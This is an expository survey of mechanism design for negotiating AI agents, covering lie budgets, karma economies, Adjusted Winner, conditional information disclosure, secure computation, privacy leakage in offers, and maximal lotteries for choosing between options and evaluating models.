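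*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one part of the theorem, which had stated that agents would lie as rarely as the budget allowed. Suppose an agent has to report each of the types A, B and C once over three decisions, but its true types are A, A and B. It could report A, C, B, with one lie. If reporting C on the second decision would lead to a terrible outcome for the agent, it may prefer A, B, C, with two lies. In general, agents may lie up to t−1 times as often as the budget requires, where t is the number of types. The proportion of lies still goes to zero.

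The method's weakness is that the mediator must know how often each preference arises. If an agent cares strongly about three-quarters of its decisions but its budget assumes half, it has to understate its preferences on a quarter of all its decisions, however many there are. Conversely, an owner who persuades the mediator that its agent often has strong preferences gets a larger budget of strong claims, so the incentive to lie moves from individual decisions to the estimate behind the budget. If the agents have worked together for a long time, the mediator could base that estimate on past records, but only if the agents behaved honestly then.

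An agent may also want to leave if its preferences mean it would lose by taking part, as could happen to someone who has to sell 500 items and happens to value nearly all of them highly. Jackson and Sonnenschein let each agent reject the whole package after seeing the results. They don't let agents reject individual decisions, because an agent could exploit that option by lying selectively and then opting out selectively.

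### Karma and other artificial currencies

An artificial currency also makes agents ration their claims, but it does not fix how often they may make each one. In a karma economy, agents bid tokens for a resource that they use repeatedly. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes one round:

1. Each agent bids some of its karma and can't bid more than it has.
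2. If there are c places, the c highest bidders get them.
3. Each winner pays the lowest winning bid, and the system redistributes the payments.

Suppose two agents have 10 karma each and compete for one fast slot a night. The delay agent has an urgent job and bids 4, while the energy agent bids 1. The delay agent wins and pays 4. If the system splits this payment equally between them, the delay agent has 8 karma the next night and the energy agent has 12, so the energy agent is better placed to win when its own job is urgent.

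Agents can spend karma only on the shared resource. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that agents value it only because they will want the resource again, so designers needn't assume that money measures value equally well for everyone. Karma is not strategyproof, though, because an agent's best bid depends on how often it expects urgent jobs and on what the others will bid. The mediator doesn't need to know how often each preference arises, but the agents need some idea of it to ration their tokens well.

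People can use karma reasonably well. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly paired online participants at random and had them bid karma for a resource that they needed more urgently at some times than at others. Karma made almost everyone better off than random assignment would have. Participants did best when their bids were, on average, within about one unit of the theoretical optimum, and they still benefited when they were off by 3 or 4 units.

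*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies a version in which agents can't save credits, because any left over at the end are worthless. The mediator sets each agent's budget before the agent learns what it wants. The paper proves a guarantee for the buyers' total benefit that holds in every equilibrium of a suitably chosen version, so the mediator doesn't have to rely on the agents reaching a good one. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because an agent still has to work out its best bid.

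### Adjusted Winner, a fair rule that is not safe

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner, a procedure for dividing several goods between two parties. According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015), New York University has patented it, and it would have recommended an agreement very close to the one Israel and Egypt reached during Jimmy Carter's presidency.

Each agent distributes 100 points among the goods, and each good goes to the agent that gave it more points. The agent with the higher total then hands over goods, or part of one, until the totals are equal. Suppose A's true points are 70 for processor time and 30 for storage, and B's are 50 and 50:

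1. A gets the processor time, worth 70 points to it, and B gets the storage, worth 50.
2. A hands over a fraction f of the processor time such that 70(1−f) = 50 + 50f. This gives f = 1/6.
3. Each agent ends up with 58.3 points.

If A knows B's points, it can report 51 and 49 instead. A still gets the processor time but seems to be only one point ahead, so it hands over just 1% of that time. A gets 69.3 by its true points, and B gets 50.5.

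The lie is dangerous if A is wrong about B. This table also shows what happens if B's true points are 55 and 45:

| B's true points | A's report | A's true result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | (70, 30), honest | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| (50, 50) | (51, 49) | 69.3 | 50.5 |
| (55, 45) | (70, 30), honest | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| (55, 45) | (51, 49) | 34.0 | 51.9 |

In the last row, B outbids A for the processor time and A gets mostly storage. An agent that doesn't know its partner's points therefore has good reason to be honest, and Adjusted Winner may work well as long as the points stay secret. If B's points leak, B can lose nearly 8 points.

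A strategyproof rule would remove this risk, but A and B would each get fewer points than they do under Adjusted Winner when both are honest. Cheung studies the same problem of two agents dividing goods without payments, with each agent's scores adding up to 1. For two goods, one of his strategyproof rules always achieves at least 5/6 of the highest possible total. In effect, each agent buys the goods with virtual money at prices that depend only on the other agent's report, so it can't lower its own prices by lying. Applying his formulas to A and B gives A 51.8 points and B 52.6, which is only about 2 points more than B gets when A exploits Adjusted Winner.

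Cheung also found that a rule can guarantee slightly more than 5/6 (about 83%) of the best total by leaving part of the goods unallocated. But he calculated that no strategyproof rule for two goods can guarantee more than about 86%.

### Whether AI agents report honestly

A strategyproof rule makes honesty an agent's best choice, but the agent may not recognise this. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language-model agents in markets that match each participant with one partner. Results were generally more stable and efficient when a central rule collected everyone's rankings and computed the matches than when the agents negotiated freely.

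The agents reported their rankings honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments, but their honesty did not always follow the incentives. Top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule, did not always produce more honest reports than EADA, which is not strategyproof. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that truthful bidding in a sealed-bid VCG auction depended on the model.

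These results suggest that some models report honestly more out of habit than calculation. This habit doesn't hurt an agent under the median or DRF, but under Adjusted Winner, a partner that knew the agent's points and was willing to lie could exploit it.

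## Revealing information only on conditions

Strategyproof rules remove the reward for lying, but they don't stop a recipient from using an honest report against its sender elsewhere. An agent can limit this risk by controlling who learns its information and what they may do with it. If the agent can prove what it knows, for example with a signed log, its partner doesn't have to worry about false claims, as it would with cheap talk. But the agent may still prefer to keep the information secret, even if sharing it could help both sides.

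### Why useful information stays secret

Arrow observed that a buyer won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but has no reason to pay once they know. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with the story of John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker who found a way to determine longitude at sea. Harrison showed his marine chronometer to officials to claim a large government reward, but they kept changing the conditions, and he got his money only after forty years and the king's intervention.

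In their model, a seller has an invention that is worth more with a buyer's investment than without it. Suppose it is worth 0.8 with the investment and half as much if the seller develops it alone:

| What happens | Seller's score | Buyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The seller keeps the invention secret | 0.4 | 0 |
| The seller reveals it and the buyer uses it without paying | 0 | 0.8 |
| They trade at the price given by the Nash bargaining solution | 0.6 | 0.2 |

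The buyer and seller would both rather trade than have the invention stay secret. But the seller has to reveal the invention first, and the buyer then does best by taking it without paying. The seller expects this and so reveals nothing.

### When silence counts as bad news

Secrecy doesn't always work, because others can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose an agent sells computing time and can prove from signed logs how reliable its machines are. An hour on them is worth 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 credits to a buyer, all equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect an hour to be worth.

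1. If no seller shows its logs, buyers pay the average, 80. A seller worth 90 or 100 can get more by showing them.
2. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller is worth 60, 70 or 80, and pay 70. The seller worth 80 now shows its logs too.
3. That leaves silent sellers worth 60 or 70, so buyers pay 65, and the seller worth 70 shows its logs.
4. Only the worst seller stays silent, and its silence tells buyers as much as its logs would.

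Economists call this unravelling, and it goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. It can fail for several reasons:

- Proof may cost too much. If showing the logs costs 12 credits, the process can stop with the three lowest sellers silent. Each gets 70, while the one worth 80 would keep only 68 after paying for proof. A cost of 4 credits wouldn't stop it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless proof would leave some senders with less than they would get for the worst possible information.
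- Buyers may not know whether the seller has any logs. Silence could then mean only that it has none, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains.
- Buyers may have only a few possible responses, the case that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies. If the price is fixed at 75 and buyers can only take it or leave it, they will buy from a silent seller worth 80 on average, so even the best seller gains nothing by showing its logs.
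- The sender may not know what its audience wants to hear, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out.
- Buyers may not be suspicious enough. In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

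### When the receiver sets the terms

The computing seller wants buyers to think highly of its machines, but a customer who would pay a high price wants to hide this, because a seller who learns it can charge that price. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never gain by revealing everything, because the receiver chooses the terms afterwards.

Suppose a good is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and the seller names one final price. If the buyer can prove nothing, the best price for the seller is 0.5. Averaged over all possible values, the results are:

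| What the buyer proves | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| That its value is below 0.5, if it is | 0.156 | 0.313 |
| Its exact value | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a buyer who proves that its value is below 0.5 gets a price of 0.25. A buyer with a higher value can't prove this and pays 0.5 as before. Some buyers can now afford a good that was too expensive for them, so both sides gain.

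The last row can be an equilibrium too. If the seller treats silence as a sign that the buyer's value is 1, it charges a silent buyer 1, and the buyer does no better by staying silent than by proving its exact value. The buyer would be better off with no means of proof. Being able to prove something can therefore hurt an agent, even if it never volunteers the proof.

Ali and colleagues prove that such games have many equilibria. Under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can produce almost any pair of average scores that the sender could have produced by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. They apply this to genetic tests in insurance, where letting customers disclose their results could leave them better or worse off than banning disclosure would, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches.

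### Programs that disclose only to committed partners

The buyer would be safer if it could reveal its value only to a seller that had already committed to a fair price. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can do this because they can read each other's programs. It builds on Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea for the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one.

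DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Their game works like this:

1. Each agent learns its own information and submits a program. All agents know how likely each possible piece of information was beforehand.
2. Each program reads the others and decides which agents to disclose to. It discloses everything or nothing, and nothing it discloses can be false.
3. Each program chooses an action, which can depend on what the others disclosed and on a shared random number.

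The agents first need a plan for what each of them should do under every possible combination of private information. Each agent then submits a program. If all the others have submitted the same program, it discloses its agent's private information to them and follows the plan. If one agent has submitted something else, the program discloses the information only to the agents that complied, so the deviating agent learns nothing, and joins them in punishing it.

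In one example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a division of the territory, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would also discover where the weak point is, and country 1 could then attack there.

Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The territory is worth 1 to each country, and war costs each of them 0.1. Country 1 thinks that country 2 is probably weak, so it offers 0.2, the least a weak country would accept. If country 2 is in fact strong, the outcomes are as follows, assuming that an attack on the weak point gains country 1 0.05 and costs country 2 0.2:

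| What country 2 does | Country 1's score | Country 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing, rejects the offer and fights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lets the inspectors in without conditions | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Discloses only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 and not to attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Unravelling fails because country 2 would rather fight than expose its weak point. Conditional disclosure prevents the war and leaves both countries better off. A weak country 2 would also like the offer of 0.7, but it can't prove that it is strong.

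The main theorem says which outcomes agents can reach in this way. A set of average scores can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some plan based on everyone's information would produce it.
- Given what it knows about itself, each agent expects at least as much as it could get if all the others acted together against it and kept their information from it.

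In the proof, an agent that submits a different program faces the punishment described in the second condition, so it can't expect to do better than under the plan. Conversely, every equilibrium meets both conditions. The theorem covers every Pareto-efficient outcome that gives each agent this minimum, and it doesn't require a common unit.

When agents cannot prove their information, they can reach far fewer outcomes. In an earlier model by the economist Françoise Forges, agents could commit to actions but not prove their information, so a plan also had to ensure that nobody gained by pretending to have different information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this requirement can make efficient bargaining impossible.

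Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so voluntarily, and unravelling would resolve the uncertainty about its strength. But even being able to disclose selectively doesn't make every desirable outcome possible. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an auction in which two firms both pay their bids and the higher bidder wins. The prize is worth between 0 and 1 to each firm, with every value equally likely. A firm that values it at 0.8 normally bids 0.32 and gains 0.32 on average. If the programs disclosed both values and let the firm with the higher one win with a token bid, the same firm would gain almost 0.64 on average.

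### Getting the programs to work

Requiring identical code is impractical, because two programs that behave the same way may be written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that runs its partners' programs to determine what they would do. This could go on forever, since those programs may also be running it. To prevent this, the program has a small probability ε of disclosing or cooperating without checking. Copies of the program use shared random numbers, so they all stop checking together.

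A program must not be able to tell whether a partner is only simulating it. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in reality. The unchecked cooperation also lets an agent gain by deviating, but if ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The program also occasionally punishes a partner that would have cooperated.

The model makes strong assumptions about what agents can verify. An agent must show that the code it shared actually controls it, without that code revealing its private information to its partner. The partner must also interpret the commitment correctly. In a neural network, a commitment may exist only implicitly in millions of numbers, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments without coordination between their developers. They describe the framework as an ideal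 that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet.

### A room that forgets

One way to keep the information private is to put copies of the agents in a secure box where they can read each other's code but can't act outside it. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside. Stephenson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for inventors, using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't read. Inside it, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. If they agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything.

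The hardware can also prove which program it is running, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have broken into such systems, for example by timing how they use memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between several providers, so that a set number of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each provider that tampers with its hardware has an even chance of being caught and loses C if it is. By their formula, theft is unprofitable if the secret is worth up to C when one provider could act alone, or up to 21C when three would have to collude. If an invention is worth more than the limit, its seller can still safely reveal part of it.

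The agents also need to recognise when they are in a secure environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models. Each played an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about an invention, and another model scored how much it disclosed, from 0 to 1. The researchers used no secure hardware and changed only what the model was told:

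| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but a successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half on average, which is a more serious problem because a dishonest partner could make the same claim.

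### Computing an outcome from encrypted inputs

Agents can also compute a joint outcome without showing anyone their inputs. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation. Suppose three agents on the cluster have ideal settings of 30, 60 and 90 hundredths and want to know only the mean. Each splits its number into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The pieces add up to the number if everyone keeps only the last three digits of each sum:

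| | Held by agent 1 | Held by agent 2 | Held by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's pieces (ideal 30) | 412 | 905 | 713 |
| Agent 2's pieces (ideal 60) | 128 | 340 | 592 |
| Agent 3's pieces (ideal 90) | 777 | 56 | 257 |
| Subtotal | 317 | 301 | 562 |

Each agent publishes only its subtotal. The subtotals add up to 1,180, whose last three digits are 180, so the mean is 60. An agent that sees a single piece learns nothing about the number it came from. This simple version assumes that everyone follows the instructions, but more elaborate methods detect cheating and can compute any function a computer can, including a median. They replace the trusted mediator but require more computation.

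Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, present a system that uses a form of encryption that allows calculations on numbers without decrypting them. Before two agents bargain, the system checks whether the buyer's maximum price is at least the seller's minimum. The agents learn only "yes" or "no", and the check takes about 0.12 seconds on a high-end device.

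Encryption does not stop agents from lying about their inputs. Agent 1 can still pull the mean down by entering 0 instead of 30, and the others can't see that it lied. A system can require a bank's signature on an account balance, but nobody can certify what an agent wants. The agents would do better to compute the median, which is strategyproof.

The result can also reveal an input. Agent 1 can subtract its own 30 from the total of 180 and learn that the other two ideals add up to 150. If there were only one other agent, Agent 1 would know that agent's ideal exactly. An agent can also enter false inputs and draw inferences from the results. If a buyer could repeat the price check as often as it liked, it could enter $256, then $128 or $384 depending on the answer, and so on. With nine checks, it could find the seller's limit to the nearest dollar in a range of $512. The system therefore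 has to limit how often agents can run the check.

With only two agents, cryptography can't in general guarantee that both get the result, because one may learn it first and leave.

### What the offers give away

After the price check, Roy and Singh's agents bargain by exchanging ordinary offers, which can reveal the limits that the encryption protected. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, prompts buyers to infer the seller's reservation value from its offers, timing and messages. A protocol in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) avoids this by running the whole negotiation under secure computation and revealing only the final agreement. But many agents will have to bargain with partners that don't use such a system.

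In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent can spend up to $3,000 on health insurance. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, although the agent never states one. The shopping agents revealed information in conversation, but Alice's agent can reveal it through numbers alone. Rani distinguishes four sources of leakage, which are the agent's response time, the size of its concessions, the shape of the path those concessions follow, and how quickly its offers settle.

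Rani's definition of privacy adapts differential privacy, a standard from the analysis of databases. An observer should find it hard to distinguish two similar limits, θ and θ′, from the offers. Formally, for any set S of possible offer sequences,

Pr(offers in S, given θ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(offers in S, given θ′) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the agent behaves almost the same way under both limits. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any sequence is at most about 11% more likely under one limit than under the other.

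An agent that concedes by a fixed formula fails this test badly. If it starts from $2,400 and closes a third of the original gap to its limit in each round, it offers $2,600 and then $2,800. Anyone who knows the formula can work out that the limit is $3,000. Rani's method adds a random amount to each offer, larger in early rounds and smaller near the end, then lowers any offer above the agent's limit to that limit.

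Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Three kinds of prediction program learned to estimate the limit from fixed concessions. An estimate counted as correct if it was within about $300, which guessing the middle of the range would achieve about 10% of the time:

| Prediction program | Correct, fixed concessions | Correct, randomised concessions |
|---|---|---|
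| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |

A neural network that could adapt to the randomised offers did only slightly better, at 34.1%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching a deal took 1.43 times as long.

The effect on price is less favourable than Rani suggests. The study measures value as the final price divided by the agent's limit, and counts the rise from 0.890 to 0.908 as a small gain. For a buyer like Alice it would be a loss, because she would pay about $2,724 instead of $2,670. With four times as much noise, correct estimates fell to 26.5% on average. But the price rose to 95.4% of the limit, and a buyer hides its limit to avoid paying close to it.

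The formal guarantee is also weak at these settings. In the last round, ε alone is 20, which would allow a sequence of offers to be almost 500 million times more likely under one limit than under another. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and relies on the measured drop in accuracy as practical evidence. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public ceiling. In the experiment, the agent capped them at its private limit instead, which a partner could discover by noticing that no offer exceeded it.

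The method randomises offers but not response times, and Rani tested it only against observers that take no part in the negotiation. A negotiating partner can reject a reasonable offer just to see how far the agent will move, or compare its behaviour across many negotiations. Rani leaves such partners to future work.

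## When comparisons run in a circle

An agent reveals less if it only says which of two options it prefers. Its answers don't show how strong its preferences are, so a mediator can count them without a common unit. But when several agents answer, the majority's preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if every agent's own ranking is consistent.

### Three consistent agents

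Three agents on the cluster have to choose between maintenance plans A, B and C, which they rank as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Agent 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so none is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by a majority.

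Majority votes on the cluster's power setting can't produce a cycle if the number of agents is odd and each prefers settings closer to its ideal. More than half the agents have ideals at or above the median ideal, so a majority prefers the median to any lower setting. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers it to any higher one.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a summary of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread in political elections. The paper also reports simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Agents that choose from long lists should therefore expect more cycles than voters with a few candidates.

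The same table can describe a contest between three AI systems, with tasks as its rows instead of agents. Suppose the tasks are coding, writing and mathematics, they come up equally often, and each ranks the systems as one of the agents did. Then A does better than B two times out of three, as does B against C and C against A.

Systems that play against each other directly can have even stronger cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a company tests three negotiating programs. A wins 60% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 80% against A. The margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses, so the three margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Votes by agents with consistent rankings can't produce these margins. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three results and disagrees with at least one, so the margins from such votes can't add up to more than 1, and here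 they add up to 1.2.

### What a single rating hides

Leaderboards usually turn such results into one rating per system. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each system a number r and predicts that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A is rated above B and B above C, the model must predict that A usually beats C, so it cannot represent a cycle in which C usually beats A.

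Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate rating for each option, the ratings rank the options by average win rate. A voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century ranks them the same way. Developers often fit the same rating model to people's choices when they train language models.

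Among the negotiating programs, B and C each win 55% of their games on average, while A wins 40%. The fitted ratings therefore put B and C level, with A below them:

| Contest | Actual win rate | Prediction from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 40% |
| B against C | 70% | 50% |
| C against A | 80% | 60% |

All three predictions are 20 percentage points too low. A company that read only the ratings would expect B to beat A, and would lose most of its games if a rival used A.

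The ratings also depend on who enters. If C's owner enters a copy of A, C gains an easy opponent and its average rises to 63%, while B gains a difficult one and its average falls to 50%. The copy breaks the tie in C's favour although no program has changed.

### Whoever sets the order can choose the winner

A group could instead vote on two plans at a time and keep the winner for the next vote. With the three agents' rankings, the result depends entirely on the order:

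| First vote | Then the winner faces | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C |
| B against C | A | A |
| C against A | B | B |

The plan that enters last always wins. Someone who controls the order and knows the cycle can therefore choose the result without changing any votes, and honest agents reveal the cycle when they report their rankings.

The group can even choose a plan that every agent considers worse than another. Let D be plan C with a pointless delay, so that all three agents rank D just below C. The mediator first puts C against B, and B wins. Then A beats B, and finally D beats A with the votes of agents 2 and 3. The group ends up with D, although every agent prefers C.

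Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, measure how much harm an unfavourable order can do. Options arrive one by one, and the group must either keep its current choice or switch to the new option. It cannot return to an option it has rejected. One version of the problem judges a choice by the agents' total distance from it. A non-random rule that sees all the rankings at once can keep this total within 3 times the lowest possible. When the options arrive in the worst order, no non-random rule can guarantee better than about 3.6 times, and the paper's best guarantee for any number of options is about 4.2 times. Adding the distances assumes that they share a unit across agents.

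### The maximal lottery

A maximal lottery needs no order because it uses all the pairwise margins together to set the probabilities of a random choice. These probabilities come from a game between two imaginary players. Each names an option, and the first player gains the margin by which their option beats the second player's, while the second loses the same amount. The maximal lottery is the best strategy in this game, so no option beats it on average.

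For the three programs, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C:

1. Against A, option B has a margin of −0.2 and C has 0.6. The average is zero if 0.2b = 0.6c, so b = 3c.
2. Against B, option A has a margin of 0.2 and C has −0.4. The average is zero if 0.2a = 0.4c, so a = 2c.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so 6c = 1. This gives a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6.

Each column of this table confirms that the lottery breaks even against one opponent:

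| Option and its probability | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B, 1/2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, 1/6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 | 0.067 − 0.067 = 0 | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |

A company that picks its program this way before each game wins half its games on average, whichever program its rival uses.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. So if C beat A by more, B's probability would rise and, oddly, C's would fall. This is because a player who expects more C should choose B, which beats C, more often.

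Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984. A theorem by John von Neumann implies that a maximal lottery always exists. With an odd number of voters there is only one, and a computer can find it quickly.

### What the lottery needs and what it guarantees

The agents only have to say which of two options they prefer, so rescaling or bending their scores has no effect. Brandl and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't even require an agent's preferences to be complete or consistent. An agent that can't rank two options can abstain on that pair. The rule also has these properties:

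- If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects it with certainty.
- If two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group can choose it too. This is population-consistency.
- Close variants of an option share the probability that the option would have had alone, in proportion to how they would do against each other. The other options keep their chances. This is composition-consistency.
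- An option has no chance if everyone prefers some other option to it, so D could never win.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both kinds of consistency, given mild technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible options. They also prove that no rule can have both without using probabilities. The earlier paper proved this for electorates described as percentages, and the new one covers any finite number of voters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposed maximal lotteries for comparing AI agents, partly because of these properties.

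Composition-consistency keeps an owner from gaining by entering a copy of A, because the two copies would share A's third. It doesn't stop an owner from registering extra agents to vote.

The rule also needs the full list of options at the start. If the three agents could choose only between A and B, A would win and B would have no chance. Once C is added, each option should have a 1/3 chance, but a group that decides as options arrive may already have rejected B.

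The lottery's most serious drawback is that it ignores strength of preference. In the example of the five children, four would get one more toy under x, and the fifth would die. The lottery still selects x with certainty, because x wins by four votes to one.

### Lies, and Gibbard's theorem on random rules

Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example with five agents. Two rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. One of the agents that prefer B gains by claiming to rank them C, A, B:

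| That agent's report | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (honest) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| C, A, B | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The agent has put its favourite, B, last, yet B's chance stays the same. The lie moves two-fifths of the probability from the agent's worst option to its second choice, so the agent gains whatever its exact scores are. To find such a lie, the agent must know roughly how the others will vote, so leaks matter here too.

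An agent can gain by lying even when there is a Condorcet winner, because the lie can create a cycle. Suppose three agents rank the options B, A, C; A, B, C; and C, A, B, so that A beats both of the others. If the first agent instead reports B, C, A, the votes form a cycle, and a maximal lottery gives each option a chance of 1/3. The first agent gains if its score for A is closer to its score for C than to its score for B.

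*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt and Lederer, 2023) shows that, with an odd number of agents, choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof if every set of reports the agents could submit, honest or not, has one. It also shows that if enough of the possible sets of reports lack a Condorcet winner, essentially only random dictatorships remain strategyproof.

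A random dictatorship picks one agent, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that agent's favourite option. Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that depend on only one agent and rules that choose between only two options. If the lottery must also never pick an option when all agents prefer the same alternative to it, only random dictatorships remain. The theorem assumes that agents are never indifferent between options, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) explains.

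Random dictatorship is fairer than it sounds if every agent has the same chance of being picked. It needs very little information, since each agent only names its favourite. It also works when options arrive one at a time, because the mediator can secretly pick an agent at the start and follow that agent's preferences.

A random dictatorship can't select a compromise. For example, three agents might each score a different favourite at 1, a common second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0. A random dictatorship would give each agent an average of 1/3, although all of them would rather have the second choice for certain. A maximal lottery would select the second choice, because it beats every other option by two votes to one.

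Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) show in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategyproof rule, meaning one that never rewards lying, can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of options. With ten options, the limit is 20%. One rule reaches it by giving each option a probability proportional to the number of pairwise votes it wins, but that rule can also select an option that everyone considers worse than another. Mediators therefore have to choose between a rule that is safe against lies and one that reliably finds a compromise.

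### When the population changes

Even with honest votes, a small change in who votes can transform a maximal lottery. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, a paper from February 2026, illustrate this with an invented example. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which makes a cycle. Calculating the lottery for different mixtures gives:

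| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model 3 goes from almost half the probability to none because two people in a hundred are different.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible populations. If any mixture of English and Spanish speakers is possible, the lottery selects model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third, and wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in either group. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2, even though it loses to model 1 in both groups, because it beats model 3.

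The method was tested on 37,109 votes cast in 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes covered 23 models. About 70% concerned prompts in English, and the rest were in Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so there was no cycle at the top of the pooled votes. The fully robust lottery spread its probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

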